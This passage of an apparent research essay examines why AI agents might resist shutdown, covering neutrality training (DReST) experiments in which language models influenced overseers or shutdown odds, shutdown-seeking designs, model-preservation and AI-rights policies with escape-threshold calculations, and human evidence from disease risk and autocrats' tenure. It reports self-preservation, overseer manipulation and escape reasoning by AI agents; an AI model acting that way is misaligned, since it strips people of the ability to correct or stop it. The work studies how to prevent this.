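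The agent with two hazards shows why this distinction may be hard to maintain. A neutral agent would see no benefit in escaping the owner's lottery, but might still move to hidden servers because they were more reliable. Thornley discusses a similar accident, in which an agent builds a paper-clip factory on top of its shutdown button because that happens to be the best site. He thinks having several ways to shut the agent down is enough, because the agent is unlikely to block them all by chance. But reliable hardware tends to be hard to switch off, so it may not be by chance that protection from accidents also protects the agent from shutdown.

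Thornley also describes a loophole that he, following Soares and colleagues, calls managing the news. Suppose a coin toss will determine the agent's prospects. Before the toss, the agent can build a robot that will resist shutdown on its behalf only if the result is good. Long runs then look better on average, because a larger share of them follow a good result. A neutral agent may build the robot for that reason, though after the toss it would have no reason to spend resources on resisting shutdown. Thornley expects such commitments to cause little trouble in practice, because they take resources and people can make them harder.

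### Training agents to be neutral

Thornley, Roman and colleagues introduced a method for training agents to satisfy POST in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (2025). They called it DReST, for Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories. The agent plays the same small game many times in a row without remembering earlier rounds, and earns less for choosing a length that it has already chosen often. The reward for collecting a coin of value c is

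λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

Here, i is the current round number, k is the number of lengths available, and a is how many times the agent has already chosen the current length. The constant λ is between 0 and 1. Dividing by m, the most the agent could collect in a run of that length, removes the advantage long runs would otherwise have.

Suppose λ is 0.9, runs come in two lengths, and the agent chose the long run in seven of its first nine rounds. In the tenth round, the formula multiplies the reward for a long run by 0.77 and the reward for a short run by 1.30. An agent with a memory could alternate between the lengths, but the best policy for an agent without one is to choose each length half the time and collect as much as possible in whichever run it chose. The γ that makes other agents impatient can still make a DReST agent prefer to finish a task sooner, so designers can combine the two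 approaches.

The 2025 experiments used simple agents in a single gridworld, a grid of cells with walls and coins. Cullen and colleagues trained neural networks on 976 gridworlds of up to five by five cells and tested them on 200 others. Each world had a button that delayed shutdown. They measured neutrality on a scale where 0 means always choosing the same episode length and 1 means choosing two lengths equally often. Agents trained with ordinary rewards scored 0, and DReST agents scored about 0.75 or 0.77, depending on the training algorithm.

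The DReST agents also collected 74% of the coins available in runs of the length they had chosen, compared with 67% and 64% for ordinary agents. Cullen and colleagues hadn't expected this. The ordinary agents did better on the worlds they had trained on, so random choice probably kept the DReST agents from overfitting to those worlds.

They also fine-tuned a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, on written descriptions of similar choices. In one test, the model could earn a higher expected reward by influencing a human overseer, at the expense of human oversight. It did so 47% of the time after DReST training, compared with 91% for a model trained with ordinary rewards. DReST roughly halved the rate, but people could not rely on an agent that undermines its overseer in nearly half of all cases.

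A later version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* reports a closer test of Neutrality on two somewhat larger models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In one question, the model drafts a speech for a mayor. It has a 60% chance of being shut down early, with a draft scoring 4 out of 10, and a 40% chance of being shut down later, with a draft scoring 9. It can spend time cutting the chance of early shutdown to 30%, but this lowers the draft's score by one point in either case. Spending the time raises the expected score from 6 to 6.5, so a model that maximised its expected score would do so and a neutral one would not.

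Across 500 such questions, DReST training cut the average probability of influencing shutdown from 62% to 30% for Qwen and from 42% to 23% for Llama. Before training, influencing shutdown was each model's most likely answer to more than half the questions, and afterwards it almost never was. The training questions had involved only guaranteed outcomes, so the models had extended what they learned to choices between uncertain outcomes, as Thornley's argument implies competent agents should.

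The researchers also asked the models questions to check whether they had learned Neutrality or something cruder. Qwen favoured influencing shutdown when this improved its score for each length of run, and was close to indifferent when it left those scores unchanged. Llama was reluctant in both cases, which looks more like a general aversion to changing the odds of shutdown. Thornley doubts that such aversions are dependable, though this one might be welcome. None of these tests gave a model a long task with a real shutdown procedure that it could interfere with.

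### The safety tax

Thorstad objects that neutrality imposes a high safety tax, meaning that it sacrifices too much performance for safety. He compares the neutral agent to a tax dodger who reasons that he will either go to jail or not, and that either way he is better off keeping his money. The dodger ignores that paying his taxes makes jail less likely. Similarly, a neutral agent does its best for each length of run but ignores that it could make the run longer.

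In Thorstad's gridworld, the agent has two steps and can gain three more by pressing a button. An ordinary agent presses it and collects both coins. A neutral agent presses it only some of the time, no matter how many coins it could collect in the longer run. Cullen and colleagues' measure of usefulness doesn't count this loss, because it compares each run only with the best possible run of the same length. They acknowledge that the expected number of coins would be closer to what people ordinarily mean by usefulness.

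The agent can lose any number of coins, but only a limited share of what it could have collected. If it can collect 2 coins' worth in a short run and 4 in a long run, and chooses each half the time, it averages 3, a loss of a quarter. If the long run allows 100, it averages 51, a loss of just under half. The loss never exceeds half with two run lengths, but it could approach 90% with ten.

Thornley anticipates the comparison with the tax dodger by discussing a similar case, in which a shady character offers to protect a parked car for $10. Whether the windscreen ends up intact or smashed, the owner would rather have the $10 as well. The owner should still pay, because they prefer an intact windscreen without the $10 to a smashed one with it. The neutral agent has no corresponding preference for a long run over a short one, so it isn't making a mistake by its own standards.

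That answers the charge of irrationality, but a user whose agent steals $2 and forfeits $100 still loses out, however consistent the agent's preferences are. A better reply about such losses is that a neutral agent performs badly mainly when it has to decide for itself how long to run. If its owner decides, it can plan and invest much as any other agent would. The lost performance then comes largely from the agent's refusal to extend its own life even when this would be useful, which is the behavior that people who worry about shutdown want.

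Whether neutrality is worth its drawbacks depends on how likely agents without it are to resist shutdown. Thorstad thinks that undue pessimism about the problem has led researchers towards needlessly burdensome solutions, and that ordinary concern for people's wishes may be enough. Thornley intends POST as a backstop in case agents lack that concern. A company could reasonably want neutrality in an agent that runs unsupervised for months but consider it unnecessary in one that answers customers' emails.

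DReST also hardly slowed training in the gridworlds, even though the agent must repeat each game 32 times. In the test worlds, DReST agents already collected a larger share of the available coins than ordinary agents did after 10 million of the 100 million training steps.

### Agents that want to stop, or that put the request first

Another approach, which Goldstein and Robinson propose in *Shutdown-Seeking AI* (2025), is to make shutdown the agent's final goal, so that it does useful work in order to be shut down. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) points out that an agent that seeks shutdown is fairly safe but not very useful if it can switch itself off. People must therefore keep the switch out of its reach until the work is done.

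An agent that places negative value on continued operation has no reason to invest in its own safety, but shutdown would reward it instead of punishing it. Suppose each year of operation is worth −1 to the agent, and the discount rate ρ is 0.01. If the annual shutdown hazard is 0.01 for compliance and 0.50 for defiance, compliance is worth −50 and defiance about −2. The agent would therefore accept a heavy loss to misbehave. Thornley notes more generally that an agent with a reason to cause its own shutdown may deliberately do things that people dislike.

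An owner could avoid this by granting shutdown only for good work and responding to misconduct in some other way. But if the misconduct is dangerous enough, the owner will have to shut the agent down at once, and a capable agent will know that. The design is more attractive as an emergency measure, because an agent that has escaped all other control and can reach its own off switch would at least shut itself down.

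*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) gives the shutdown instruction strict priority over every other task. The agent compares options by their task results only if they respect the instruction equally well. This preference is non-Archimedean, meaning that no amount of the lesser good can add up to the greater one. Even an agent with an unlimited horizon would have nothing to gain from disobeying, since a million years of timber sales couldn't outweigh one ignored instruction.

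A strict priority can work badly when the agent is uncertain. If every action slightly affects the chance that the agent will obey a future request, an agent that applied the rule to that chance would spend all its time raising it and never work on the timber. A usable version of the rule would have to ignore risks below some small threshold, which somebody would have to set.

Thornley notes a suggestion that designers could also convince agents that shutdown is impossible. Such agents would have the long horizon of an agent safe from shutdown and no reason to protect themselves. He points out that a capable agent may discover the truth, and that one that doesn't may distort its other beliefs to fit the false one. A neutral agent can know exactly how much influence it has over its own shutdown, but it doesn't act on that knowledge.

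### Making shutdown less final

Some policies instead try to give AI systems less to fear. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. It also promised to interview models before retiring them and to record any preferences they expressed about future models, though it did not promise to act on those preferences. One reason was that Claude models had sometimes misbehaved in tests when they faced replacement.

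Whether preserving an agent's weights makes it less inclined to resist shutdown depends on what it expects to happen to them. Suppose an agent has a 10% yearly hazard of retirement and a discount rate ρ of 1%, and believes that after each retirement it has a 90% chance of being restarted on the same terms twenty years later. The prospect of being restarted raises the value of continuing to operate from 9.1 to 27.5. Preservation therefore lengthens this agent's horizon, because it now counts payoffs from its later periods of operation.

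The chance of a restart has a much smaller effect on the agent's incentive to avoid retirement. The loss from retirement falls from 9.1 units of value to 7.2, because each retirement takes away a smaller share of a future that has become more valuable. If the agent has no pure time preference, these two effects cancel exactly, and retirement deprives it of ten years' payoff whatever the chance of a restart, unless the restart is certain.

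The effect of preservation on escape attempts depends on how people treat agents that try to escape. Suppose, as before, that a successful escape would make the agent perfectly safe. Without preservation, the agent would try to escape if its chance of success were above 9%. This threshold stays the same if people would preserve and perhaps restart the agent even after a failed attempt, but rises to about 28% if they would permanently delete it for trying and failing.

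By this reasoning, preservation discourages escape only if a model would lose it by misbehaving, and Anthropic's promise covers every publicly released model, however it behaved. A conditional promise would deter more, but it would also bring back the threat of permanent deletion and give models a reason to hide misconduct. An unconditional promise may still help in ways the calculation leaves out. A model might regard the survival of its weights as its own survival, as some models in Hao and Ho's experiment did after training. Such a model would lose little by being retired, even if nobody ever restarted it.

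### Rights and the gains from cooperation

Salib and Goldstein, in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), want to offer capable AI systems something better than storage, namely the rights to own property, make contracts and sue for damages. They argue that without legal rights, humans and AI systems with different goals would be in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does best by attacking, whatever the other does. With these rights, both sides could make many small trades, and the prospect of further trade would be worth more to each than a conflict.

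These rights raise the payoff of compliance and lower its hazard. Suppose an AI system without rights has a 10% yearly hazard even if it behaves well, because its owner may replace it at any time. With a ρ of 1% and a yearly hazard of 50% for defiance, defiance becomes tempting once its yearly payoff is only 4.6 times that of compliance. If legal protection lowers the hazard of compliance to 1%, the threshold rises to 25.5 times. If the system can also keep enough of its earnings to double its yearly payoff from compliance, the threshold rises to 51 times the original payoff.

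The policy is meant to lengthen horizons, since it relies on agents that care about future trade. It would have little effect on an agent with a ρ of 1. A neutral agent would ignore the longer life that good behaviour could bring, though it would still care about losing property or paying damages. Companies that train their models to be impatient or neutral would therefore lose some of the benefit that Salib and Goldstein hope for.

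A more secure agent also needs better odds before it will try to escape. If escape would bring perfect safety, lowering the hazard of compliance from 10% to 1% raises the chance of success the agent needs from 9% to 50%, and lowering it to 0.1% raises that chance to 91%. This holds only if ρ is positive or some hazard would remain after escape. Otherwise, the agent would accept almost any odds of reaching perfect safety unless its legal protection were already perfect.

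A longer horizon is most dangerous in an agent whose chance of escape is growing. An agent that will attempt escape only when it has an even chance of success may behave perfectly for years while its abilities improve, and it could improve its chances further by spending the property that the law lets it keep.

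## Evidence from people whose risk of death changed

People who expect a long life have reason to plan ahead, which in turn gives them reason to quit smoking and so live longer. A correlation between patience and long life therefore can't show which one causes the other. To find out whether hazard shortens the effective horizon, researchers need a change in the risk of death that people didn't cause themselves. An inherited disease and a free medicine have both produced such changes.

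### Huntington disease

Huntington disease slowly damages a person's movement, thinking and mood. Symptoms usually begin between the ages of 30 and 50, death follows about twenty years later, and no treatment slows the decline. Each child of an affected parent has a 50% chance of inheriting the mutation, and since 1993 a genetic test has been able to show for certain whether they carry it.

Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey (2013), in *Limited Life Expectancy, Human Capital and Health Investments*, compared people who started with this same even chance and then learned whether they carried the mutation. The comparison tests the first step of the feedback argument, from hazard to horizon. Education and training are good measures of horizon because people put in time and money early and benefit over decades. Carriers completed less of both. The elasticity of college attendance with respect to life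 expectancy was about 1.0, so a 10% shorter life expectancy went with roughly 10% less college attendance.

According to an earlier version, Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey (2012), a 25-year-old who has no symptoms but knows they carry the mutation can expect to live to about 60, compared with about 80 for someone who knows they don't. Among people tested before age 30, carriers were about 30 percentage points less likely to complete college.

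Only 5% to 10% of people at risk take the test, and those who do may be unusually inclined to act on the result. The researchers therefore also compared people by when their symptoms began. People whose symptoms started between 17 and 24 were 14 percentage points less likely to begin college than people who had no symptoms by 35, and 33 points less likely to finish. People whose symptoms started between 25 and 30 were just as likely to begin college, but 14 points less likely to finish. In both groups, the gap in education appeared at about the age when people found out they were affected.

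Two checks support this reading. Carriers who took the test later in life had as much education as non-carriers, as expected if they had chosen their schooling before they knew their results. Early symptoms reduced the training people took to get promoted, but not the routine training that came with their jobs.

But the disease differs from the hazard in the timber example. It poses little danger to a 25-year-old carrier in the next few years but takes away the decades after 60, so it acts more like a deadline than a constant yearly risk. Carriers also lose about 35 healthy years, compared with about 20 years of life. They may skip college partly because they expect to be too ill to work, which lowers the payoff u in the earlier formula rather than raising h. Distress at the news could also affect their decision. The study is strong evidence that people invest less when they have fewer good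 years ahead, but the risk of death accounts for only part of the loss of those years.

### Free HIV treatment in Malawi

In Malawi, by contrast, the risk of death fell. In 2004 the government began to offer free antiretroviral therapy, which slows the progression of AIDS. Researchers were already surveying a set of villages, and the treatment reached nearby clinics shortly before the 2008 survey. Baranov and Kohler, in *The Impact of AIDS Treatment on Savings and Human Capital Investment*, compared the same people before and after the treatment arrived, and those who lived close to a clinic with those who lived further away. Distance matters because few people in rural Malawi own a car and patients must travel to the clinic repeatedly.

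The average person lived about 9 kilometres from a clinic that offered treatment. Living about 6 kilometres nearer raised the chance of having any savings by 10 percentage points. It also raised spending on education by about $2.50 per child, or 2% of a year's reported earnings, and gave children an extra 0.3 years of schooling. Savings and education pay off over many years. Spending did not rise on clothes, or on seed and fertiliser, which pay off by the next harvest.

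The effects were about as large among people who tested negative for HIV. The medicine didn't improve their health, but it made a future infection less likely to kill them. Reported earnings did not change, so higher incomes probably don't explain the result. Baranov and Kohler can't rule out that relief from the stress of the epidemic improved people's mental health and led to some of the investment.

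The schooling result matches theory, since a longer life gives people more time to benefit from their education. Leung noted that theory makes no clear prediction for savings, and Baranov and Kohler add further reasons. People who expect more healthy working years may need to save less for old age, and people who were saving for AIDS-related illness and funerals can stop. But a longer life also makes long-term investments more attractive, and people who can't borrow have to save before they can make them. Savings rose in these Malawian villages, but another population might therefore respond differently.

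Some of the extra schooling may also have little to do with the parents' own horizons. The treatment lengthened the children's life expectancy too, and parents who care about a child's future have reason to invest in it however long they themselves expect to live. The savings are better evidence about people's goals for themselves, though people also save for their heirs.

The survey also asked people to estimate their risk of dying, using beans to represent chances out of ten. Before the treatment arrived, they put their risk of dying within five years at 39% on average. The true figure for people in their late thirties was about 10%. If the hazard were constant, these risks would be about 10% and 2% a year, giving survival horizons of ten years and nearly fifty. The villagers went to about three funerals a month, which probably explains why they overestimated the danger.

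Living 6 kilometres nearer to treatment added about six years to the life expectancy that people's answers implied. This study is unusual in having measured the hazard people believed they faced, which matters because an agent acts on that belief. An earlier study by Thornton of people who learned whether they had HIV found no lasting change in what they believed about their status, so it couldn't show whether such a change would have affected their savings.

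### When one danger recedes

In the Huntington disease and Malawian clinic cases, people adjusted their plans to a hazard they had not changed themselves. The feedback argument also requires that an agent does more to protect itself once it is safer. The closest human test is whether people try harder to avoid other causes of death when one is removed.

Dow, Philipson and colleagues (1997) argue in *Health investment complementarities under competing risks* that because people die only once, they will work on reducing their most pressing danger until their remaining risks are about equal. If a vaccine removes one danger, they should try harder to avoid the others, as the theory of increasing returns implies.

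Dow and colleagues tested this with data from the United Nations' Expanded Program on Immunization. A tetanus vaccine gives no biological protection against unrelated causes of death, so if those causes also become less common where people receive the vaccine, a change in behaviour is a plausible reason. They found evidence of such spillovers between causes of death that are linked by behaviour but not medically.

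Oster and colleagues call this evidence suggestive and note its limits as proof of cause. A government that expands vaccination may improve its clinics or its advice to parents at the same time. The evidence also does not fully match the feedback argument. Dow, Holmes and colleagues, in *Disease Complementarities and the Evaluation of Public Health Interventions*, state the prediction for a person who faces several dangers at once, but the tetanus in question mainly kills newborn babies. The extra effort therefore came from parents protecting a child who had become more likely to live, not from people protecting themselves because their own horizons had lengthened.

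The Huntington study avoids this problem because the person who faces the disease also decides what to do about other risks. Carriers who learned their status, from the test or from symptoms, were much less likely to quit smoking than comparable people who hadn't received such news. After allowing for age, those whose symptoms began earlier were also less likely to have ever been screened for cancer. They were less likely to be up to date with screening too, but that difference was only marginally significant.

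This is the human version of the timber agent with the retirement lottery. A danger that a person can't influence weakens their motive to reduce the dangers they can. If most deaths from smoking come after 60, quitting does little for someone who expects to die at 60 anyway. Other explanations are possible. Some carriers may smoke to cope with the news, and people who already see many doctors may not want another appointment. But it would be something of a coincidence if separate explanations like these pushed both smoking and screening in the direction the theory predicts.

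HIV treatment makes infection less deadly, so it gives people less reason to avoid infection but more reason to avoid other dangers. Baranov and Kohler acknowledge that some people may take more sexual risks once treatment is available. But they cite evidence from South Africa that life expectancy rose and new infections fell, which suggests that any increase in risk-taking was too small to cancel the benefit. Similarly, an agent with a good backup might become careless about hardware failure but more careful about deletion.

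In the vaccination and Huntington studies, the first change in hazard came from outside, and the researchers then observed a single round of responses. They didn't follow people who had stopped smoking to see whether quitting led them to plan further ahead and take up still more protection. The studies therefore support only one turn of the loop.

### Dangers that people can't control

The psychologist Daniel Nettle built a model of health behaviour around a similar idea. Brown and Pepper (2024) use it in *The Uncontrollable Mortality Risk Hypothesis* to explain why poorer people tend to smoke more and exercise less even in countries with free healthcare. Looking after one's health takes effort that could go into earning money, making friends or finding a partner. That effort brings less benefit to someone who may die first from traffic, violence or bad air, and poorer people face more of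 these dangers. In evolutionary terms, they therefore do better to put less effort into their health. This shortens their lives further and widens the original inequality.

The formula V = u/(ρ + h) gives a simple version of this. Suppose that a person's yearly payoff u is 1, that ρ is 1%, and that healthy living uses up a fifth of the payoff and removes a hazard of 1% a year. If the hazard they can't control is 2%, healthy living raises V from 25 to 26.7, so they choose it and face a total hazard of 2%. If the hazard they can't control is 4%, healthy living lowers V from 16.7 to 16, so they don't choose it and face a total hazard of 5%. A difference of two percentage points in the hazard they can't control therefore leads to a difference of three points in their total risk of death.

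The reverse also holds. If the authorities cut the uncontrollable hazard from 4% to 2%, the person starts living healthily and the total falls from 5% to 2%. Brown and Pepper call the extra benefit the "double dividend of safety". In this example the process then stops, because the person has used the only protection available. Such feedback can therefore enlarge a change in hazard without continuing indefinitely.

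Three experiments have tested the hypothesis directly. Pepper and Nettle (2014), in *Out of control mortality matters*, gave people information about life expectancy where they lived, then asked them to choose organic fruit or chocolates of equal value as a possible prize. In the first experiment, 72 people in the UK gave their age, sex and postcode online and received invented statistics. Some read that people like them died 13 years younger than average, perhaps because of factors such as traffic accidents and air pollution. Others read that people like them lived 13 years longer than average, perhaps because of diet and exercise. In the first group, 31% chose fruit, compared with 57% in the second.

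That experiment changed the length of life and the degree of control together. The second experiment, with 195 people, varied them separately and added a control group that received no information about life expectancy.

| What people read about their area | Cause: accidents and violent crime | Cause: diet and exercise |
|---|---|---|
| People are living longer than in 2000 | 51% chose fruit | 71% chose fruit |
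| People die younger than elsewhere in England | 51% chose fruit | 75% chose fruit |

The odds of choosing fruit were about 2.6 times as high when the cause was diet and exercise. Whether people read about longer or shorter lives made no detectable difference. The third experiment took place in a shopping centre, where 237 people thought they were answering an opinion poll. Of those asked a question implying that people were living longer because they took better care of themselves and had more control over their healthcare, 34% chose fruit, compared with 22% of those asked a question implying that the cause was safer roads and less crime. The difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

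Pepper and Nettle conclude that control over danger matters more than danger itself, but the second experiment gives reasons for doubt. In the control group 55% chose fruit, about the same as among people who read about accidents and crime, so reading about uncontrollable danger didn't put people off fruit. A message about diet and exercise raised the figure, but it may simply have reminded people to eat well. The shopping-centre question about people looking after themselves has the same weakness.

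The left-hand column of the table is a better test of the double dividend, because one of its messages describes uncontrollable dangers as shrinking and the other describes them as unusually high. Nettle's model implies that people who learn that their roads and streets have become safer should choose fruit more often, but the two groups chose it equally often. The groups had only about a hundred people in total, so the experiment could have missed a real difference of 15 or 20 percentage points. Still, it doesn't support the link that the feedback argument depends on. The messages in the first two experiments also didn't affect how much people said they intended to exercise, drink or look after their health.

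Surveys give the hypothesis more support, though less than they first seemed to. Pepper and Nettle asked Americans how likely they would be to reach the average life expectancy if they made the maximum effort to look after their health. Subtracting the answer from 100% gives the risk that a person thinks is beyond their control. People who put this risk higher reported much less effort to stay healthy, and this perceived risk accounted for about 90% of the link between social position and effort. In *The Relationship Between Perceived Uncontrollable Mortality Risk and Health Effort*, Brown and Pepper (2024) repeated the analysis with 1,463 people in the UK and found the same relationship, but perceived risk accounted for only 24% of the link between social position and effort.

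Brown and Pepper also combined the three available surveys in a small meta-analysis. The correlation between uncontrollable risk and effort was −0.66 among 521 Americans in 2012, −0.25 in the British sample and −0.15 among 325 Americans in 2021. Squaring these correlations shows that perceived risk can account for 44%, 6% and 2% of the variation in effort, respectively. They describe the pooled effect as medium-sized, but the results differ so much that the average is not very informative. The two later surveys, whose samples were chosen to resemble the national population, suggest a small effect.

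All three surveys asked people about risk and effort at the same time, so they can't show that one leads to the other. A person in poor health might see little chance of a long life and also have little energy for exercise. The wording may also inflate the correlation, since both questions ask about the effort people make to "look after your health and ensure your safety".

Brown and Pepper describe a neighbourhood renewal programme in north-east England that dealt with problems such as damp and draughty housing. Afterwards, residents felt safer and smoked less. In a similar programme in Glasgow, people in improved homes were less likely to smoke and more likely to eat fruit and vegetables. The theory predicts these changes in real behaviour, but the fall in smoking may owe more to the comfort of a warm, dry home or to lower stress than to a longer horizon.

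### Do patient people live longer?

The studies so far examine whether a change in danger changes people's plans or effort. A feedback loop also requires that planning further ahead help people survive. Two studies measured people's patience and then recorded who died.

In *Time Preferences Predict Mortality among HIV-Infected Adults Receiving Antiretroviral Therapy in Kenya*, Thirumurthy, Hayashi and colleagues (2015) asked 220 people who had recently started treatment to imagine winning a prize and to choose between 550 shillings (about $7) at once and 1,000 shillings in a year. Over the next 48 weeks, 9.3% of those who wanted the money at once died, compared with 3.1% of those who preferred to wait. After adjustment for age, wealth and other factors, the odds of death were 3.84 times as high for the impatient group. But only 13 people died, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.03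 to 14.50, so the true difference could be very small or very large.

If patience keeps people alive by making them take their medicine, the impatient participants should have missed more doses. The study tracked doses with pill bottles that recorded each opening. Among the impatient participants, 42% took at least 90% of their doses, compared with 50% of the patient ones. The difference is in the expected direction, but it could easily be due to chance.

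Illness may explain the deaths better than impatience does. The researchers had no CD4 counts, which measure how far HIV has damaged the immune system, so they relied on patients' reports of recent tiredness, which were more common in the impatient group. Someone who is very ill may take the money now because they doubt they will be alive in a year, or because they need it for food or transport. In the first case, the danger of dying caused the impatience, which supports the claim that a higher risk of death shortens people's horizons but is not evidence that patience saves lives.

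The second study, *Temporal Discounting Is Associated with an Increased Risk of Mortality* (Boyle, Yu and colleagues, 2013), followed 406 older Americans without dementia, most of them in their eighties. The researchers asked each person to choose between $1,000 now and $1,100, $1,200 or $1,500 in a year. Over an average of 3.6 years, 62 of them died. The people who discounted the future most were about twice as likely to die as those who discounted it least. The relationship persisted after the researchers adjusted for age, sex and education, and when they also adjusted for mental ability, diseases of the heart and blood vessels, or a sense of purpose in life.

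These adjustments make the result harder to dismiss, but they don't cover everything that could produce it. Boyle and colleagues point out that people may discount the future because they feel they have little time left, a feeling the study didn't measure. Early brain disease, too mild to count as dementia, could both make people impulsive and shorten their lives. The loop requires a route from impatience to death. Long habits of smoking or poor diet might be that route, but controlling for several of their consequences barely weakened the relationship.

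The correlation that these two studies found between patience and survival could come from the feedback loop, a one-way effect in either direction, or a disease that affects patience and survival separately. Measuring patience before death doesn't settle which explanation is right, because an illness can come before both. To show that patience protects people, researchers would have to make some people more patient and then compare their survival with other people's.

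### How much of human impatience comes from danger

The Kenyan study also shows that people's risk of death explains little of their impatience. Anyone who prefers 550 shillings now to 1,000 in a year has a discount rate of at least 60% a year. Even among the patients who made that choice, the death rate was only about 10% a year, so the actual danger accounts for less than a fifth of their impatience. Fear of death might explain most of it if they overestimated their risk as much as the Malawian villagers did. The older Americans' risk of death was about 4% a year, while anyone who prefers $1,000 now to $1,500 in a year has a discount rate of at least 40%.

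The people studied were patients with a deadly infection and people near the end of their lives. For people and animals generally, Tannira and Bettencourt report that discount rates predicted from mortality alone are ten to a hundred times lower than measured rates. This gap is the main limit on the human evidence, because if the risk of death accounts for only a small part of the discount rate, even a large fall in that risk will hardly lengthen the horizon.

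Tannira and Bettencourt suggest several causes for the rest. Waiting may mean missing other opportunities, an uncertain reward is worth less to someone who dislikes risk, and food spoils. People close to subsistence can't put off consumption at all, so they look impatient in an experiment however much they care about the future. A choice between two payments can't separate these causes, because a reward that grows more slowly affects the choice in exactly the same way as a higher discount rate.

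In one example, people with different levels of education all face the same risk of death, but the wages of the more educated peak later and higher, so they retire later. An observer might think they are naturally more patient or face less danger, although only their wages differ. The surveys of health effort could be misread in the same way, because people who live in dangerous places are often also poor. This is less likely with the Malawian study, which compared the same people before and after treatment arrived and found no change in their earnings.

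A rough calculation shows why safety could matter so much in Malawi and so little elsewhere. Suppose people discount the future by 9.9% a year for reasons other than the risk of death. A young adult in a rich country might face a hazard of about 0.1% a year and so have an effective horizon of ten years. Halving that hazard would lengthen the horizon by about 18 days. A villager who believes the hazard is 10% a year has an effective horizon of about five years, and halving the hazard would lengthen it by about 20 months.

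The timber agent responded so strongly to its own safety because hazard made up its whole discount rate. Most people also have other reasons to hurry. Human studies can show that a longer expected life changes what people do, but the size of that change is a poor guide to its size in an agent that never gets hungry and has little or no pure time preference.

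## Evidence from rulers and company managers

Being shut down is more like losing office than like dying of an illness, because other people decide whether to keep a ruler or chief executive, who can do a lot to influence that decision. Rulers and chief executives also make long-term choices that outsiders can observe, such as whether to respect property or build a factory.

### Olson's two bandits

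In the 1920s, warlords controlled much of China. They taxed people heavily and pocketed much of the money, yet most people in the territory of one warlord, Feng Yu-hsiang, apparently preferred him to the bandits his army suppressed. In *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*, the economist Mancur Olson (1993) explained this by comparing two kinds of thief. A roving bandit takes whatever he can and moves on, so people have little reason to produce anything. A stationary bandit stays in one place and keeps other thieves out. He collects more over time by taking only part of people's income, because they then have a reason to work and invest. He also gains from keeping the peace and providing other public goods that increase the income he taxes.

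The ruler still acts in his own interest, setting taxes at whatever rate raises the most revenue. If he receives a third of any growth in national income, he spends on public goods only until the last dollar he spends adds three dollars to that income. Olson compares him to a rancher who protects and waters his cattle.

A ruler taxes property instead of seizing it only if he expects to stay in power. Suppose a mill would sell for 100 and yields 8 a year in tax, and the ruler has a pure time preference of 1% a year. If his hazard of losing power is 30% a year, the future taxes are worth about 26 to him, so he seizes the mill. If the hazard is 5%, they are worth about 133, so he leaves it alone. Seizing and taxing are worth the same to him at a hazard of 7%. In Olson's account, a ruler with no reason to consider the future becomes a roving bandit again.

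Polishchuk and Syunyaev (2014) treat respect for property as an investment, in which the ruler gives up what he could seize now and recovers it through taxes over a long tenure. Olson thinks this gives subjects a selfish reason to wish their king a long life. A king who cares about his heirs' rule will look even further ahead.

### Autocrats' tenure and property rights

Olson and three other economists tested the theory on data from 1969 to 1990 in *Property and Contract Rights in Autocracies and Democracies* (Clague, Keefer et al., 1996). They used six measures of how safe property and contracts were, including risk ratings for foreign investors, inflation, and the share of a country's money held in banks rather than cash. That share tends to be low where people don't trust others to honour contracts.

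The number of years each autocrat had already ruled served as a proxy for how long he expected to last, which couldn't be observed. Between 1948 and 1982, the chance of a coup attempt was 32% in an autocrat's first year, 20% in his second, and below 10% in most years after the sixth. One reason for the decline is that officers obey a ruler when they expect other officers to obey him, and each year of obedience strengthens that expectation.

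Within the same country, property was more secure on all six measures the longer an autocrat had been in power, and the relationship was statistically significant for five of them. The differences were modest. Between an autocrat's second year and his tenth, the share of money in banks rose by about 2 percentage points. One risk rating improved by 0.9 points on a 16-point scale, and another by 0.8 points on a 50-point scale.

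In the same analysis, long tenure among democratic leaders brought a significant improvement on only one measure. This fits the theory, because courts and legislatures limit what such leaders can seize, however soon they expect to leave. Tenure also mattered less for autocrats who faced a partly effective legislature. The tenure of a ruling family or party, which can outlast its leader, had a larger estimated effect than the leader's own tenure on five of the six measures.

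But the falling risk of a coup might not mean that any individual ruler became safer. Suppose half of new autocrats are skilled and face a constant hazard of 5% a year, while the other half face 40%. The average hazard falls from 22.5% in the first year to about 8% in the sixth, because most of the unskilled rulers have gone by then. Skilled rulers might also protect property better from the start, which would make tenure look beneficial even if nobody's horizon had changed.

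Clague and colleagues tested whether tenure only reflected skill by adding each autocrat's eventual length of rule to the analysis. If it did, the years served so far should have had no further association with safer property. They were still associated with safer property on five measures, significantly so on three.

Good property rights might also keep a ruler in power, for instance by making the country richer. Clague and colleagues found no sign of this when they replaced an autocrat's current tenure with his tenure a year earlier or later, but the test is weak because those numbers are nearly the same. They also predicted tenure from the ruler's age when he took power and his predecessor's time in office. When they used these predictions instead, the result was significant in the expected direction for one measure and in the opposite direction for another. The evidence fits Olson's theory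 but doesn't establish that security caused the improvement.

### Safety at the country's expense

A ruler who fears a coup may seize property because he needs money to stay in power. Clague and colleagues point out that an autocrat depends on soldiers, police and key allies, and that he can buy their loyalty with what he confiscates.

Suppose a ruler earns 10 a year from his country, with a hazard of 30% and a pure time preference of 1%. He can seize the large estates to pay for a loyal guard, which would permanently cut his hazard to 10% but reduce his income to 7 a year. He does so because the value of his future in office rises from about 32 to 64. His effective horizon grows from about three years to nine, but the seizure has damaged the country he now has reason to look after. A ruler whose hazard is already 5% would refuse to give up the same income for a guard that cut his hazard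 to 4%, because the value of his future would fall from 167 to 140.

Some rulers may therefore last longer because they confiscate more. This could help explain why Besley and Ghatak reported in 2010 that regimes with longer tenure tend to have less secure property rights. Clague and colleagues found the opposite.

A secure ruler may also want something other than revenue. Marginal Revolution's *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006) objects that Olson, in much of his argument, treats the stationary bandit as something like a profit-maximiser, and gives Stalin and Mao as counterexamples. Olson himself attributes most of the social costs of autocrats to their desire for military power, prestige and larger domains. Security gives such a ruler more time to pursue those aims, which may leave his subjects worse off.

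### How takeover threats can shorten horizons

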